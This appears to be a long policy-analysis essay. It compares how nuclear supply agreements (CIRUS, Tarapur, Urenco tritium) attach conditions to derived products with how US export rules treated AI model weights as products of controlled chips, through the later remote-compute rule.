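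The 1968 system also allows substitutions, which treat material as a quantity rather than as particular atoms. A country can release plutonium from safeguards by placing the same amount of other plutonium, of similar or better quality, under them. During reprocessing, inspectors may also let the country substitute uranium enriched to at least 90 percent for up to six months, if it contains as much uranium-235 by weight as the plutonium it replaces. According to the glossary, comprehensive agreements don't allow such substitutions, because all the country's peaceful material is already under safeguards and it has none left to offer.

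A separate rule applies when a country irradiates its own uranium in a supplied reactor. Under the 1968 system, safeguards on the remaining uranium can end once a plant has separated out the plutonium, but safeguards on the plutonium continue. The US-UK agreement has no automatic release of this kind.

The obligation to the supplier also ends separately from IAEA safeguards. Under the US-UK minute, nuclear material is released from the obligation once both governments agree in writing that it is no longer usable for any activity relevant to safeguards. They must take account of any IAEA determination but don't have to follow it, and they can agree to release the material for another reason. The IAEA could therefore stop inspecting a batch of waste while the American obligation on it continued.

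Ordinary equipment also needs a written release, and officials can write off items such as a worn-out pump. The minute is stricter about enrichment and reprocessing plants, their critical parts and the related know-how. If these stay in the country, the obligation under the agreement ends only when the two governments agree to cover them under another agreement to which the supplier is a party. The minute has no procedure for writing off a centrifuge design, for example.

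Sending items abroad ends the recipient's duties only if the transfer complied with the agreement. Even then, as with the OPAL plutonium, the supplier usually still has a claim against someone else. Britain's list of approved destinations can include only countries or groups with their own nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The two governments also seek confirmation that the items will come under that agreement on arrival.

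### After the agreement ends

The 1968 IAEA system had a serious weakness in that it allowed safeguards to end when the safeguards agreement expired. Every generation of plutonium could be covered for 20 years and all of it could be free of safeguards the next day. The system's document only called it "desirable" for agreements to provide for continued safeguards on produced material.

The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) was the first published version of the supplier guidelines. In it, the exporting governments undertook to export listed items only under IAEA safeguards with "duration and coverage provisions" that followed GOV/1621, a paper of the IAEA's Board of Governors. This made the length of safeguards a common condition of sale. Without one, a buyer could have looked for the supplier willing to accept the earliest expiry date.

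Congress addressed the same problem in section 123. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the safeguards guarantee in requirement 1 lasts as long as the recipient controls the items, "irrespective of the duration of other provisions" and even if either side terminates or suspends the agreement. None of the other eight requirements includes such language, so the negotiators of each agreement have to decide which other obligations survive the agreement.

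The US-UK agreement favours the supplier on this point. After it ends, the rules on storage, transfer, reprocessing, security, peaceful use and safeguards all continue while covered material or hardware remains in the country, unless the two governments agree otherwise. The right to demand return is not listed among the provisions that continue, and it probably lapses. Either government can end the agreement with a year's notice. If Britain tested a nuclear device containing obligated plutonium once the agreement had ended, it would break its peaceful-use promise, but the United States would have lost its clearest legal basis for demanding the plutonium back.

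The list also omits the clause on plants built with supplied know-how. A plant already under the agreement would presumably stay bound. But if Britain built its first copy after the agreement ended, the United States would have to rely on whatever written conditions came with the designs.

A government has much less reason to leave an agreement if its obligations continue after the agreement ends. It would lose future fuel and spare parts but gain no new right to use the plutonium it already has. Using that plutonium in weapons would break a promise still in force, which would give other suppliers a reason to cut off trade as well. If the obligations ended with the agreement, the government could wait for it to expire, or give notice, and keep a stockpile free of conditions. Whether obligations have survived can be disputed, and India and the United States disagreed for years about whether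 American rights over the spent fuel at Tarapur had.

Older safeguards agreements can give a country another reason not to end a newer one. When a country accepts comprehensive safeguards, it often suspends earlier agreements that covered particular reactors or materials. According to the IAEA glossary, the suspension lasts only while, and to the extent that, the agency applies safeguards under the newer agreement. If the country ends that agreement, its duties under the older one can resume.

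Even if the promise survives, it is hard to enforce without inspectors. The supplier would know the last verified quantity of plutonium, but not what had happened to it since. The US-UK minute allows either side to review plant designs, require records and send its own inspectors if IAEA safeguards are not being applied and the governments have not arranged a substitute. The inspectors must be acceptable to the host government, which may not refuse them unreasonably and whose staff normally accompany them. A dispute over whether a refusal is reasonable goes to arbitration only if both governments agree.

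Those terms may be good enough between allies. But a government that had decided to divert plutonium could keep the inspectors out, and the refusal would itself be a warning. Proportional obligations would then be especially hard to enforce, because after several years of unobserved mixing and recycling, the United States would have to work out its share from fuel records kept by the government it suspected.

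## Did the nuclear conditions hold when they were tested?

India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Mumbai that Canada had supplied on condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. India maintained that the explosion was peaceful and therefore met this condition.

CIRUS is the best-known test of an obligation on a derived product, and it went badly for the suppliers. Two other disputes ended differently. One was over spent fuel from the American reactors at Tarapur, also in India. In the other, the United States was the recipient and had to decide whether it could use uranium enriched with European centrifuges to help make tritium for its warheads.

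### CIRUS and the 1974 explosion

Canada gave India the CIRUS reactor as development aid. Under an agreement of April 1956, summarised in Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing, making and installing it, and India provided the site, labour and local materials. Separate texts covered the fuel and the heavy water. A declassified summary in the National Security Archive, a Washington collection of government records, describes the letter on fuel.

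| Supplied item | Supplier | What India promised to use only for peaceful purposes |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor | Canada | The reactor and any products resulting from its use |
| Up to 100 fuel elements | Canada | The fuel and any plutonium produced by using it |
| Heavy water | United States | The heavy water |

The reactor clause was the strongest of the three because it covered plutonium no matter who made the fuel. The fuel letter allowed for Indian-made fuel elements, but its promise would not have applied to plutonium from them. The American contract was the weakest. It restricted the heavy water but did not mention what a heavy-water reactor produces, so Washington had to argue that putting the plutonium in an explosive was a forbidden use of the water.

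No outsiders routinely inspected the CIRUS reactor. India's Atomic Energy Commission kept the records, did its own inspections and counted the fuel elements once a year, though Canada could ask for a joint audit. The IAEA did not exist when Canada agreed to supply the reactor, and CIRUS never came under its safeguards.

None of the three texts defined "peaceful". India's reading had some basis in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised other countries a share of any benefits. But the same treaty, which India refused to sign, barred its non-nuclear members from making nuclear explosives for any purpose, on the grounds that a device for digging a harbour could also destroy a city.

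The suppliers anticipated the problem. According to the National Security Archive, Canada was "unsettled" to discover in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device, and American officials considered a peaceful explosion "tantamount" to a weapons capability. In November 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would consider using CIRUS plutonium in an explosion a breach of the heavy-water contract. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi in October 1971 that an explosion would make Canada reassess its nuclear cooperation with India. Gandhi answered that the agreements did not need to be interpreted in light of a hypothetical event.

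These letters gave India fair warning, but they didn't change the contracts. One party's later view of an ambiguous promise counts for much less than wording that both accepted at the time, and India had openly rejected the suppliers' view. Canada and the United States could have stopped supplying India until it accepted their reading, but they kept trading.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976, after talks failed. It didn't get the plutonium back. By then India could make natural-uranium fuel and heavy water itself, so CIRUS no longer needed anything Canada could withhold. The cut-off instead affected a Canadian-designed power station in Rajasthan, whose second unit India finished without Canadian help.

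The American reaction was milder. The State Department first told Congress that the American heavy water had leaked away over the years and that India had replaced it before the test, but later withdrew that account. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, a polemic against the later trade deal with India, calls the original account a cover-up and traces the 1978 law to anger in Congress. Varnum, in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, writes that the explosion convinced many officials that tighter controls were needed, and that the administration's interest in agreements with Israel and Egypt a few months later added to the pressure.

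Before 1978, section 123 required a partner to promise not to use transferred material for "atomic weapons" or any other military purpose. That year, Congress replaced "atomic weapons" with "nuclear explosive device", so a government that accepts the clause can't defend a test by calling it peaceful. The new law also extended the promise to what the recipient produced with that material, as the current text does.

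The repair did not affect CIRUS, which ran until 2010, when India closed it rather than put it under safeguards. The newspaper Dawn reports that the reactor produced much of India's weapons plutonium. The experience did change Canada's terms. When the two countries resumed nuclear trade, Canada allowed exports only to Indian facilities that comply with IAEA safeguards, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission finalizes co-operation agreement with India*.

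The Rajasthan power station is a partial comparison. India and Canada had promised each other to use the plutonium from that station, and from a sister plant in Ontario, only for peaceful purposes, and a safeguards agreement published by the IAEA provided for inspections to verify this. India took the plutonium for its test from the reactor without inspectors. But the first Rajasthan unit had started up only in 1972 and had little plutonium, so inspection may not explain the choice.

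### Tarapur and the spent fuel

The United States drafted its 30-year agreement for Tarapur, north of Mumbai, with more care, and signed it in August 1963. General Electric built two power reactors there, and the United States agreed to supply the enriched fuel. India agreed to use no other fuel, to accept inspections, and not to use the material for atomic weapons or any other military purpose.

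The dispute began over reprocessing. The agreement let India reprocess the spent fuel in its own plants once the two governments had made a "joint determination" that safeguards could be effectively applied there. India read this as a technical test that required the United States to agree if inspectors could do their job at the plant. The United States thought the word "joint" gave it a veto. India built a reprocessing plant at Tarapur and asked for the determination, but the United States never gave it.

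Both readings fit the clause's wording. The Indian reading explains why the clause included a criterion, which a pure veto would not need, and the American reading explains why the drafters required a joint decision instead of leaving it to the inspectors.

After the 1974 test, the United States held up a fuel shipment until India gave a further assurance. India wrote that September that it would devote the plutonium and other special nuclear material from Tarapur exclusively to the needs of the station, unless both governments agreed otherwise. An explosion, peaceful or not, is plainly not a need of a power station, so the assurance dealt with the loophole from CIRUS without forcing India to admit that there had been one.

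The 1978 law then made comprehensive safeguards, which India rejected, a condition of further American exports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused two fuel licences in 1980, and President Carter overrode it. The House of Representatives voted to stop him, but the Senate let the shipments go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

India argued that the United States had promised fuel for the full 30 years and could not add conditions through a domestic law. If the fuel stopped, India said, its own obligations would end too. The United States controlled the supply of fresh fuel, but India held a growing stock of spent fuel that it could threaten to reprocess. In 1982 the two countries agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, safeguards would continue, and each side would keep its own view on reprocessing.

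The agreement expired in October 1993. The United States maintained that safeguards and its right of consent still applied to the fuel already supplied and to the plutonium in it. India replied that its duties had ended with the agreement. Both positions were arguable because the 1963 text lacked an express survival clause like the one in the US-UK agreement. India nevertheless signed a new safeguards agreement for Tarapur with the IAEA in 1994, so the inspectors stayed.

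As far as is publicly known, India did not reprocess the American fuel during the dispute, probably partly because the station still needed imported enriched uranium. France had by then stopped selling to countries without comprehensive safeguards, so China and then Russia supplied the uranium. This weakened American leverage, but both countries sold under IAEA safeguards, so inspections continued.

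The legal question was never settled. The United States had withheld consent to reprocessing, but after concluding a new agreement with India in 2008, it consented in advance to reprocessing under agreed procedures. Varnum counts this among a few controversial "blanket consent" exceptions, along with those for Euratom and Japan, and notes that South Korea wanted similar treatment.

The condition held at Tarapur, but India had only a modest incentive to break it. India could make weapons plutonium without inspection in its CIRUS reactor and, from 1985, in the larger Dhruva reactor. Plutonium from power-reactor fuel would have been less suitable for weapons, and taking it would have meant a confrontation with the IAEA.

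### Urenco's centrifuges and American tritium

The third case tested a nuclear-weapon state, the United States. Urenco, a consortium owned by the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, runs an enrichment plant near Eunice, New Mexico. Its centrifuge technology entered the country under the Washington Agreement of 1992, cited earlier as an example of an obligation that the United States accepted as a recipient. The agreement's peaceful-use limit covers the enriched uranium and, in a separate phrase, any special nuclear material made using it.

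American warheads need tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts their explosive yield. About 5.5 percent of it decays each year, so the supply needs constant renewal. The government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) makes it in reactors that also generate electricity for the public. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014), operators replace some of the usual boron rods with rods containing lithium, leave them in the reactor for about 18 months and then send them away to have the tritium extracted. Neutrons from the uranium fuel turn the lithium into tritium, but none of the fuel's uranium ends up in the warhead.

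TVA had signed contracts to buy enriched uranium from Urenco. Could that uranium fuel a reactor while it made tritium?

Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, a legal memorandum for a member of Congress, set out a broad and a narrow reading of the restriction. Under the broad reading, TVA may use the enriched uranium "only" for peaceful purposes, and making an ingredient for warheads is not peaceful. Tritium's legal category doesn't matter under this reading, because the restriction applies to the uranium. It also doesn't matter that the reactor mainly produces civilian power, because the restriction doesn't depend on the main use.

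The narrow reading relies on the words about later generations, which add special nuclear material made from Urenco's uranium. Those words would be redundant if the first restriction already covered every indirect use, and a standard rule of interpretation is to avoid making part of a text redundant. On this view, the added words set the limit of the obligation, so it covers plutonium bred from the uranium but not tritium, which the law classes as by-product material.

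Garvey also makes the practical objection that if every downstream military use counts, then lighting a military base with electricity from a Urenco-fuelled reactor might count too. A note in the US-Euratom agreement expressly allows such power, which suggests that its negotiators thought a broad peaceful-use clause might otherwise forbid it. But that agreement probably doesn't apply to the Eunice plant, because it defines "equipment" as complete reactors and whatever else the parties jointly designate, and Garvey found no published designation of centrifuges.

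Urenco took the narrow view. GAO reports the company's account that in July 2005 its managers told the Joint Committee, the British, Dutch and German body that supervises it, that TVA could use the uranium in any of its reactors. By that account, the committee confirmed that special nuclear material from the plant was for peaceful purposes, placed no restriction on the TVA contract, and did not distinguish the tritium-producing reactors from the others. This comes close to a supplier's consent, but it is the company's version of a private meeting. The State Department told GAO that a private firm's opinion carries no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments.

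The Energy Department kept to the broad reading and required TVA to use only "unobligated" uranium, meaning uranium free of foreign peaceful-use conditions, in any reactor making tritium. The U.S. government, as the recipient, therefore applied the condition more strictly than its suppliers seem to have demanded. A court would probably have deferred to that reading, because American courts give great weight to the executive's view of a treaty.

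American officials read the peaceful-use promise strictly because of the promises that other countries had made to the United States. If the United States could make tritium with Urenco's uranium, a partner could claim the right to make tritium with American uranium. State Department officials told GAO that it would be inconsistent to read the promise strictly in agreements where the United States is the supplier and loosely where it is the recipient. In 1974 India was owed few such promises as a supplier, so it had less reason to read its own strictly.

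Department officials also wanted a domestic enrichment industry to reassure foreign fuel buyers, maintain expertise and avoid depending on a foreign company for a military need. The strict reading strengthened the case for funding one. GAO criticised the department for giving Congress vague reasons, and pointed out that the policy dated from a 1998 review that assumed "ample supplies" of unobligated uranium.

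Better drafting could have avoided the argument. The US-Australian agreement on SILEX laser enrichment covers "any material" produced through the use of the supplied plant, and it defines material to include by-products. In his 1999 message sending the agreement to Congress, President Clinton acknowledged that it would rule out tritium production.

### The price of unobligated uranium

The last American plant able to enrich unobligated uranium, at Paducah, Kentucky, stopped in May 2013. GAO recommended a review of the policy the following year. GAO later recorded that the agencies looked at ways to relax the policy but decided to keep it and restore domestic enrichment.

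In the meantime the government made its stock last longer. It arranged for depleted uranium to be re-enriched before Paducah closed, and it diluted highly enriched uranium from its military reserves. It could also exchange a tonne of obligated uranium for a tonne of unobligated uranium of the same kind without moving either. These swaps let the government choose which uranium is unobligated, but they don't create more unobligated uranium. An earlier audit, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, found that such measures had delayed the date when supplies would run out from 2027 to 2038. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) now puts that date in the early 2040s.

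The permanent solution is to build new plants. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme within the Energy Department, expects tritium production to need 500,000 separative work units a year by then. A separative work unit is the industry's measure of enrichment effort. The plans in GAO's audit have three parts:

- A contractor is to install one or two sets of 120 large centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, with limited production from 2030. Two sets would meet a fifth of the tritium requirement.
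- BWXT, a nuclear services company, has a $1.5 billion contract for a pilot plant with smaller centrifuges at Erwin, Tennessee, due to start around 2035.
- A much larger plant, using either design or both, would supply most of the rest.

NNSA lists two military purposes for the Erwin plant, producing low-enriched uranium for tritium and highly enriched uranium for naval reactors. POWER's *BWXT Initiates NRC Pre-Application Process for HEU Enrichment Facility in Erwin, Tennessee* describes the plant as a source of naval fuel from about 2035, but GAO's schedule puts its conversion to highly enriched uranium at around 2049. BWXT expects to apply for a licence in early 2027.

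The company Centrus already operates 16 centrifuges at Piketon, but they can't help produce tritium because they contain a foreign part. The government is therefore treating even the smallest foreign contribution as restricting the whole output, much as a single American coolant pump can under the US-UK agreement. Urenco's plant in New Mexico supplies about a third of the enrichment that American power stations need, but none of its output may go into a reactor making tritium.

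NNSA's preliminary estimate for the programme, which covers both tritium and naval fuel, is $36.8 billion through 2052 and about $140 billion through 2105. Of the 1.7 million separative work units that NNSA eventually wants each year, 500,000 are for tritium and 1.2 million are for naval fuel. The naval part would need unobligated uranium even on the narrow reading, because the enriched uranium itself would go into warships. If Urenco's view had been accepted, the programme would have been smaller and less urgent, but still necessary.

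### Why the outcomes differed

Clearer wording would have helped in all three disputes, but ambiguity didn't always favour the recipient. India used an undefined word to justify a test. The United States had an argument at least as defensible for using Urenco's uranium but chose not to rely on it. It mattered more whether the recipient had something to lose by taking the looser reading. The United States could have undermined its own claims on dozens of partners, and India could have lost the next load of fuel for Tarapur. India didn't face that risk with CIRUS, which no longer depended on its suppliers by 1974.

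Inspection also partly distinguishes the two Indian cases. Inspectors at Tarapur would have noticed a diversion, so India could not have reprocessed the fuel for weapons without openly breaching its agreement. CIRUS had no inspectors to object when India separated the plutonium, and the suppliers could only protest after the explosion. But India did not hide the test, and earlier warning might not have changed the outcome, because the suppliers had already chosen not to act on their suspicions.

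In each case the parties could also agree on which reactor or enrichment plant had made the material. The only real argument about origin was over the leaking heavy water at CIRUS, and it gave the State Department an excuse not to confront India. With a trained model, the parties could get stuck arguing about its origin before they reached the wording of the condition.

These three cases do not show how often the conditions held. They are well known because the parties quarrelled, while routine compliance, such as the shipment of the OPAL fuel to France, attracts little attention. Secret violations would also be missing. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* reported in 2014 that no country with comprehensive safeguards and a record in good standing had used declared facilities to make material for weapons. That is encouraging, but the finding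 excludes countries that were not "in good standing" because inspectors had caught them breaking the rules, and India, which never accepted comprehensive safeguards.

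## Has any government treated model weights as a product of supplied chips?

The United States has, although it never enforced the rule. From January 2025 to November 2026, its export regulations treated the weights of the largest AI models as products of controlled chips, even if a foreign company had trained the model in its own country with its own engineers and data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with chips and how many each country could buy. BIS also put the weights of very large models on its list of controlled items and claimed authority over such weights when foreigners made them.

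### Which weights needed a licence

The list entry, numbered 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters meant any values the model learned in training, which in practice are its weights. The operation count included initial training and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but excluded collecting and preparing the data.

BIS wrote a counting method into the entry, and its example gives the same six operations per weight as the earlier rule of thumb: two for passing the data forward and four for passing the error back. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after

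10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need more than nine months to do it.

BIS used training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and accepted that better measures might emerge. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because models below that were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

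An exporter needed a licence to send these weights to any country, or to transfer them within a foreign country. BIS would normally refuse a licence, except for 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those places could use an exemption to keep weights in most of the world, if they met certain security conditions.

The rule put no new limits on foreign customers using a model through an app or a programming interface while its weights stayed on the developer's servers. BIS was worried about possession of the weights, because anyone who holds them can more easily remove the safeguards and can copy the file without limit.

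### The data centre as a factory

Controlling foreign-made weights took another legal step, because American export rules apply only to items "subject to" the regulations, and items made abroad usually aren't. The exceptions fall under foreign-direct-product rules, which cover certain foreign goods because they were made with American technology, software or equipment. For instance, an advanced chip made in Taiwan can come under US rules because the factory's machines derive from American technology.

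Section 734.9(l) extended this idea from the chip to what the chip produces. A foreign-made model was subject to US rules if

- its weights met the 4E091 definition,
- a plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, had produced them, and
- that plant or component was itself subject to US rules and on a list of advanced chips, servers and related equipment.

The weights' destination made no difference. According to the preamble, chips and servers would count as major components of a plant, so the law treated a data centre as a kind of plant and the weights as its product.

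The US claim could extend through two stages of production. For example, a Brazilian company might have trained a model at a data centre in Brazil, using chips from a Taiwanese factory equipped partly with American technology. The model would have been subject to US rules even if neither it nor the chips had ever been in the United States. Section 123's phrase "produced through the use of" works similarly.

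But the condition on weights was much narrower than a nuclear obligation and mainly restricted their movement. The Brazilian company could have trained its model and run it at home without US permission, apart from existing bans on uses such as weapons of mass destruction. The weights control gave the United States no right to inspect the model, demand its return or approve further training, and Brazil's government had not promised anything.

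### Fine-tuned and mixed cases

A note to section 734.9(l) extended the control to later versions of covered models, applying it to any foreign-made model "further trained or modified via post-training techniques such as fine-tuning, quantization" or similar methods. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. According to the preamble, a developer could not remove a covered model from the control by further training it on uncovered chips.

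The operation count was also cumulative, so a fine-tuned model started from the original model's total. If a company had taken a private model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with another 10^22, the new model would have been controlled, and so would any model fine-tuned from it. Unlike an obligated share of plutonium, the count could not shrink from one generation to the next.

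How the rule would have applied to a mixed cluster is less clear, because section 734.9(l) set no minimum share of controlled chips. If a developer had trained a model on 9,000 chips free of American technology and 1,000 controlled ones, BIS could have claimed the whole model, on the same logic as the coolant pump in the US-UK agreement. The developer could have replied that a tenth of the chips was not a "major component".

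In the reverse case, where a developer did all the original training on uncovered chips and then quantized the model on a single controlled server, it is also unclear whether that server "produced" the weights. The note on post-training was written to keep covered models from losing that status, and I doubt it was meant to extend coverage to new ones, but its wording doesn't rule that out.

### Open models and the moving threshold

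Published weights were exempt, however much compute had gone into them. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on controlled chips and kept the weights private would have needed a licence to send them to a customer in India, which BIS expected to refuse. The developer could instead have posted the weights online for anyone in India to download, and no one would have needed a licence.

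The exemption for open-weight models departs sharply from the nuclear rules, under which giving the product to everybody would be among the most serious breaches. BIS exempted these models for practical reasons. It knew of none trained with 10^26 operations or more, and it judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risk.

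BIS then adjusted the threshold for closed models, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one available for free. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations to train it than it would take to match the most capable published model. If matching that published model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would have been exempt, even though it exceeded the basic threshold. Better algorithms could not lower the adjusted threshold once it was set.

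Companies that started from an open model could also do a fair amount of private training on top. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 extra operations or 25 percent of the matching figure just described, whichever was higher. With a matching figure of 2 × 10^26, a quarter is 5 × 10^25, so that would be the limit. Starting from an open model that had itself taken 2 × 10^26 operations:

- a company that added 4 × 10^25 operations could export the result freely;
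- a company that added 6 × 10^25 and kept the result private would have needed a licence.

The preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, while the control entry gives 2.5 × 10^25. The second figure is probably the intended one, because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26 and would make the two limits meet at the basic threshold. The entry is the operative text in either case.

### Training on another model's answers

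One of the notes to 4E091 covers much of what distillation involves, though none of them uses the word. That note was aimed at synthetic data, meaning training data generated by another model.

If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the note required the developer to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. Different versions of the other model counted as one model, and the developer could not count any operation twice.

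The table shows how this would have worked for a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. The teacher took 9 × 10^25 to train, and generating its answers took 10^24.

| Student's training that uses the teacher's answers | Answers published? | Teacher's weights published? | Operations counted | Student controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | No | 1.11 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 30% | No | Yes | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
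| 30% | Yes | No | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| 8% | No | No | 2 × 10^25 | No |

In the first row, neither model reaches 10^26 on its own, but the student is controlled because the teacher's total counts toward the student's. The note therefore treated a distilled model as derived from its teacher.

The note was easy to avoid, though. A developer could publish the teacher's answers before using them, or stay below 10 percent. It might also have been able to take 9 percent from each of three unrelated teachers, because a later sentence in the note covers multiple teachers but does not make clear whether their shares were to be added together. An outsider distilling a commercial model would also rarely know how many operations the teacher had taken, so it usually could not do the calculation.

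A bigger gap was that the note didn't make a foreign model subject to American rules. It only determined whether the model was large enough to be controlled. Section 734.9(l) still required controlled chips to have produced the student. Suppose a Chinese company distilled an American model, as US developers have accused Chinese rivals of doing, and trained the student entirely on chips outside American control. The teacher's operations would have counted toward the student's total, but section 734.9(l) would not have applied, because the rule did not count the teacher as a means of production, as it did controlled chips.

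### Why the rule never operated

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it, including the weights entry and section 734.9(l). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms both removals.

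There are therefore no licensing decisions or prosecutions to learn from. BIS said it dropped the rule because the rule would burden companies, hold back American innovation and offend dozens of countries placed in a lower tier. Those complaints are mostly about the chip quotas, and the weights control had separate problems.

One objection to the rule was that a foreign developer could supply the data, the engineers, the electricity and most of the money, and still need American permission to send its own model abroad. The best answer is that the United States already made the same kind of claim over foreign-made chips, and that a buyer who disliked the condition could decline the hardware. The 18 partners also faced only light restrictions. But a company that had bought its chips in 2023 had not agreed to the condition, and the rule made no exception for it.

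A second problem was that the rule relied on the assumption that large models need American-controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that no one could perform 10^26 training operations without advanced chips, and said it had found "many" foreign developers using chips made directly with US technology. This described the market reasonably well in early 2025, but it would become less accurate as other suppliers improved, and the rule itself gave customers a reason to look for them.

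A violation would also have been hard to prove. The exporter classified its own model, and the rule contained no technical method for showing which chips had trained it. Scale would have helped BIS somewhat, because few companies have thousands of advanced chips to spare for months and their suppliers know who they are. BIS also told American cloud providers that if they helped train a covered model for a customer with headquarters outside the favoured countries, they should treat this as a warning sign and ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If the customer then exported them without a licence, the provider risked being accused of helping.

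BIS defended the control by pointing out that a leak of weights cannot be undone. A terrorist group that obtained them once could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Requiring a licence before the weights moved gave the government one last chance to check where they were going and how the recipient would store them. I find this persuasive as a case for supervising companies that obey the law, but weaker as an answer to theft, because someone stealing the weights would bypass the licensing process.

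No other government appears to have made a claim like the one in section 734.9(l). China issued draft controls on exporting AI technology in October 2026, but an ordinary control on technology leaving a country would not cover models that foreigners train abroad.

### From the weights back to the chips

When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it also issued a policy statement on AI training. BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if the supplier knew that the provider would train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same could apply to chips the provider already had.

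The chip and the model were still connected, because the model's purpose now affected whether the chip needed a licence, but the finished weights carried no condition. The licence requirement was narrow, and a Chinese company renting chips to build a commercial chatbot would not normally have triggered it.

Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for some time. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose as the controls on China tightened. A BIS rule of October 2023 had barred sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. The rule didn't specify whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. BIS now maintains that the rule has made such rentals illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its older advice that selling computing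 capacity was not subject to the export rules.

The November 2026 rule replaced the argument with a numerical threshold. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's peak speed adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

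By the standards of frontier AI, that is a small cluster. At the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier, 750 chips would do about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year:

750 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24.

A customer just under the new threshold would need more than ten years to train a model that the old weights control covered. The new rule is therefore much stricter about computing power for Chinese companies, though it places no condition on their models. The rule applies to running models as well as training them.

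A company can't avoid the threshold simply by splitting one job between buildings. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), data centres count together if they are digitally linked and share workloads, even without a physical connection. Small separate jobs at unlinked sites seem to be allowed.

The condition also stays with the hardware after installation. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer that serving covered customers above the threshold would require one. Anyone who later switches the chips to that use, or passes them on for it, must get permission. The condition still applies when American content is only a small share of a larger foreign-made system. It resembles a nuclear obligation on equipment in that it binds later holders who never dealt with the original supplier.

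Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or risk losing future supplies. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period.

### Models trained for someone else

One provision of Section 744.24 may still reach the product. A&O Shearman reads the rule as covering computing power for a customer outside China that "trains or supplies models" for an end user in China or another covered place. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) give similar readings.

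The licence requirement almost certainly covers a model made to order. Suppose a Chinese company pays a firm in Norway to train a model on 5,000 H100s and deliver the weights. The Chinese company never logs into the data centre, but the Norwegian firm uses the chips for that company's benefit. The law firms describe the requirement as covering access provided "to or for" covered companies, and "for" would have little purpose if it didn't include this arrangement.

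The rule is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The Norwegian firm might train a model for its own business and, a year later, sell copies to customers in several countries, including a Chinese company. Jones Day describes the rule as applying when remote access is used to train or supply models "provided to" covered entities, which might include this sale. But the Bureau of Industry and Security summarizes the rule as a restriction on data centres that remotely supply large amounts of compute to companies in the restricted countries, which does not obviously cover selling a copy of a finished model.

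The exporter's duty also depends on what it knew when it supplied the chips, so a sale that nobody had planned at the time should not make the original shipment illegal. The sale could still count as a later change in the chips' use, especially if the Norwegian firm kept running the model for the Chinese buyer on the same machines.

The exemption for recommender systems also depends on what the system produces. A Chinese retailer can rent foreign chips above the threshold to rank products for its shoppers, provided that the chip supplier gives BIS certain information. The retailer loses the exemption if the system generates text, images, audio, video or software. At least for this purpose, BIS now sorts models by what they do rather than by the compute used to train them.

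### Controlling the product or controlling access

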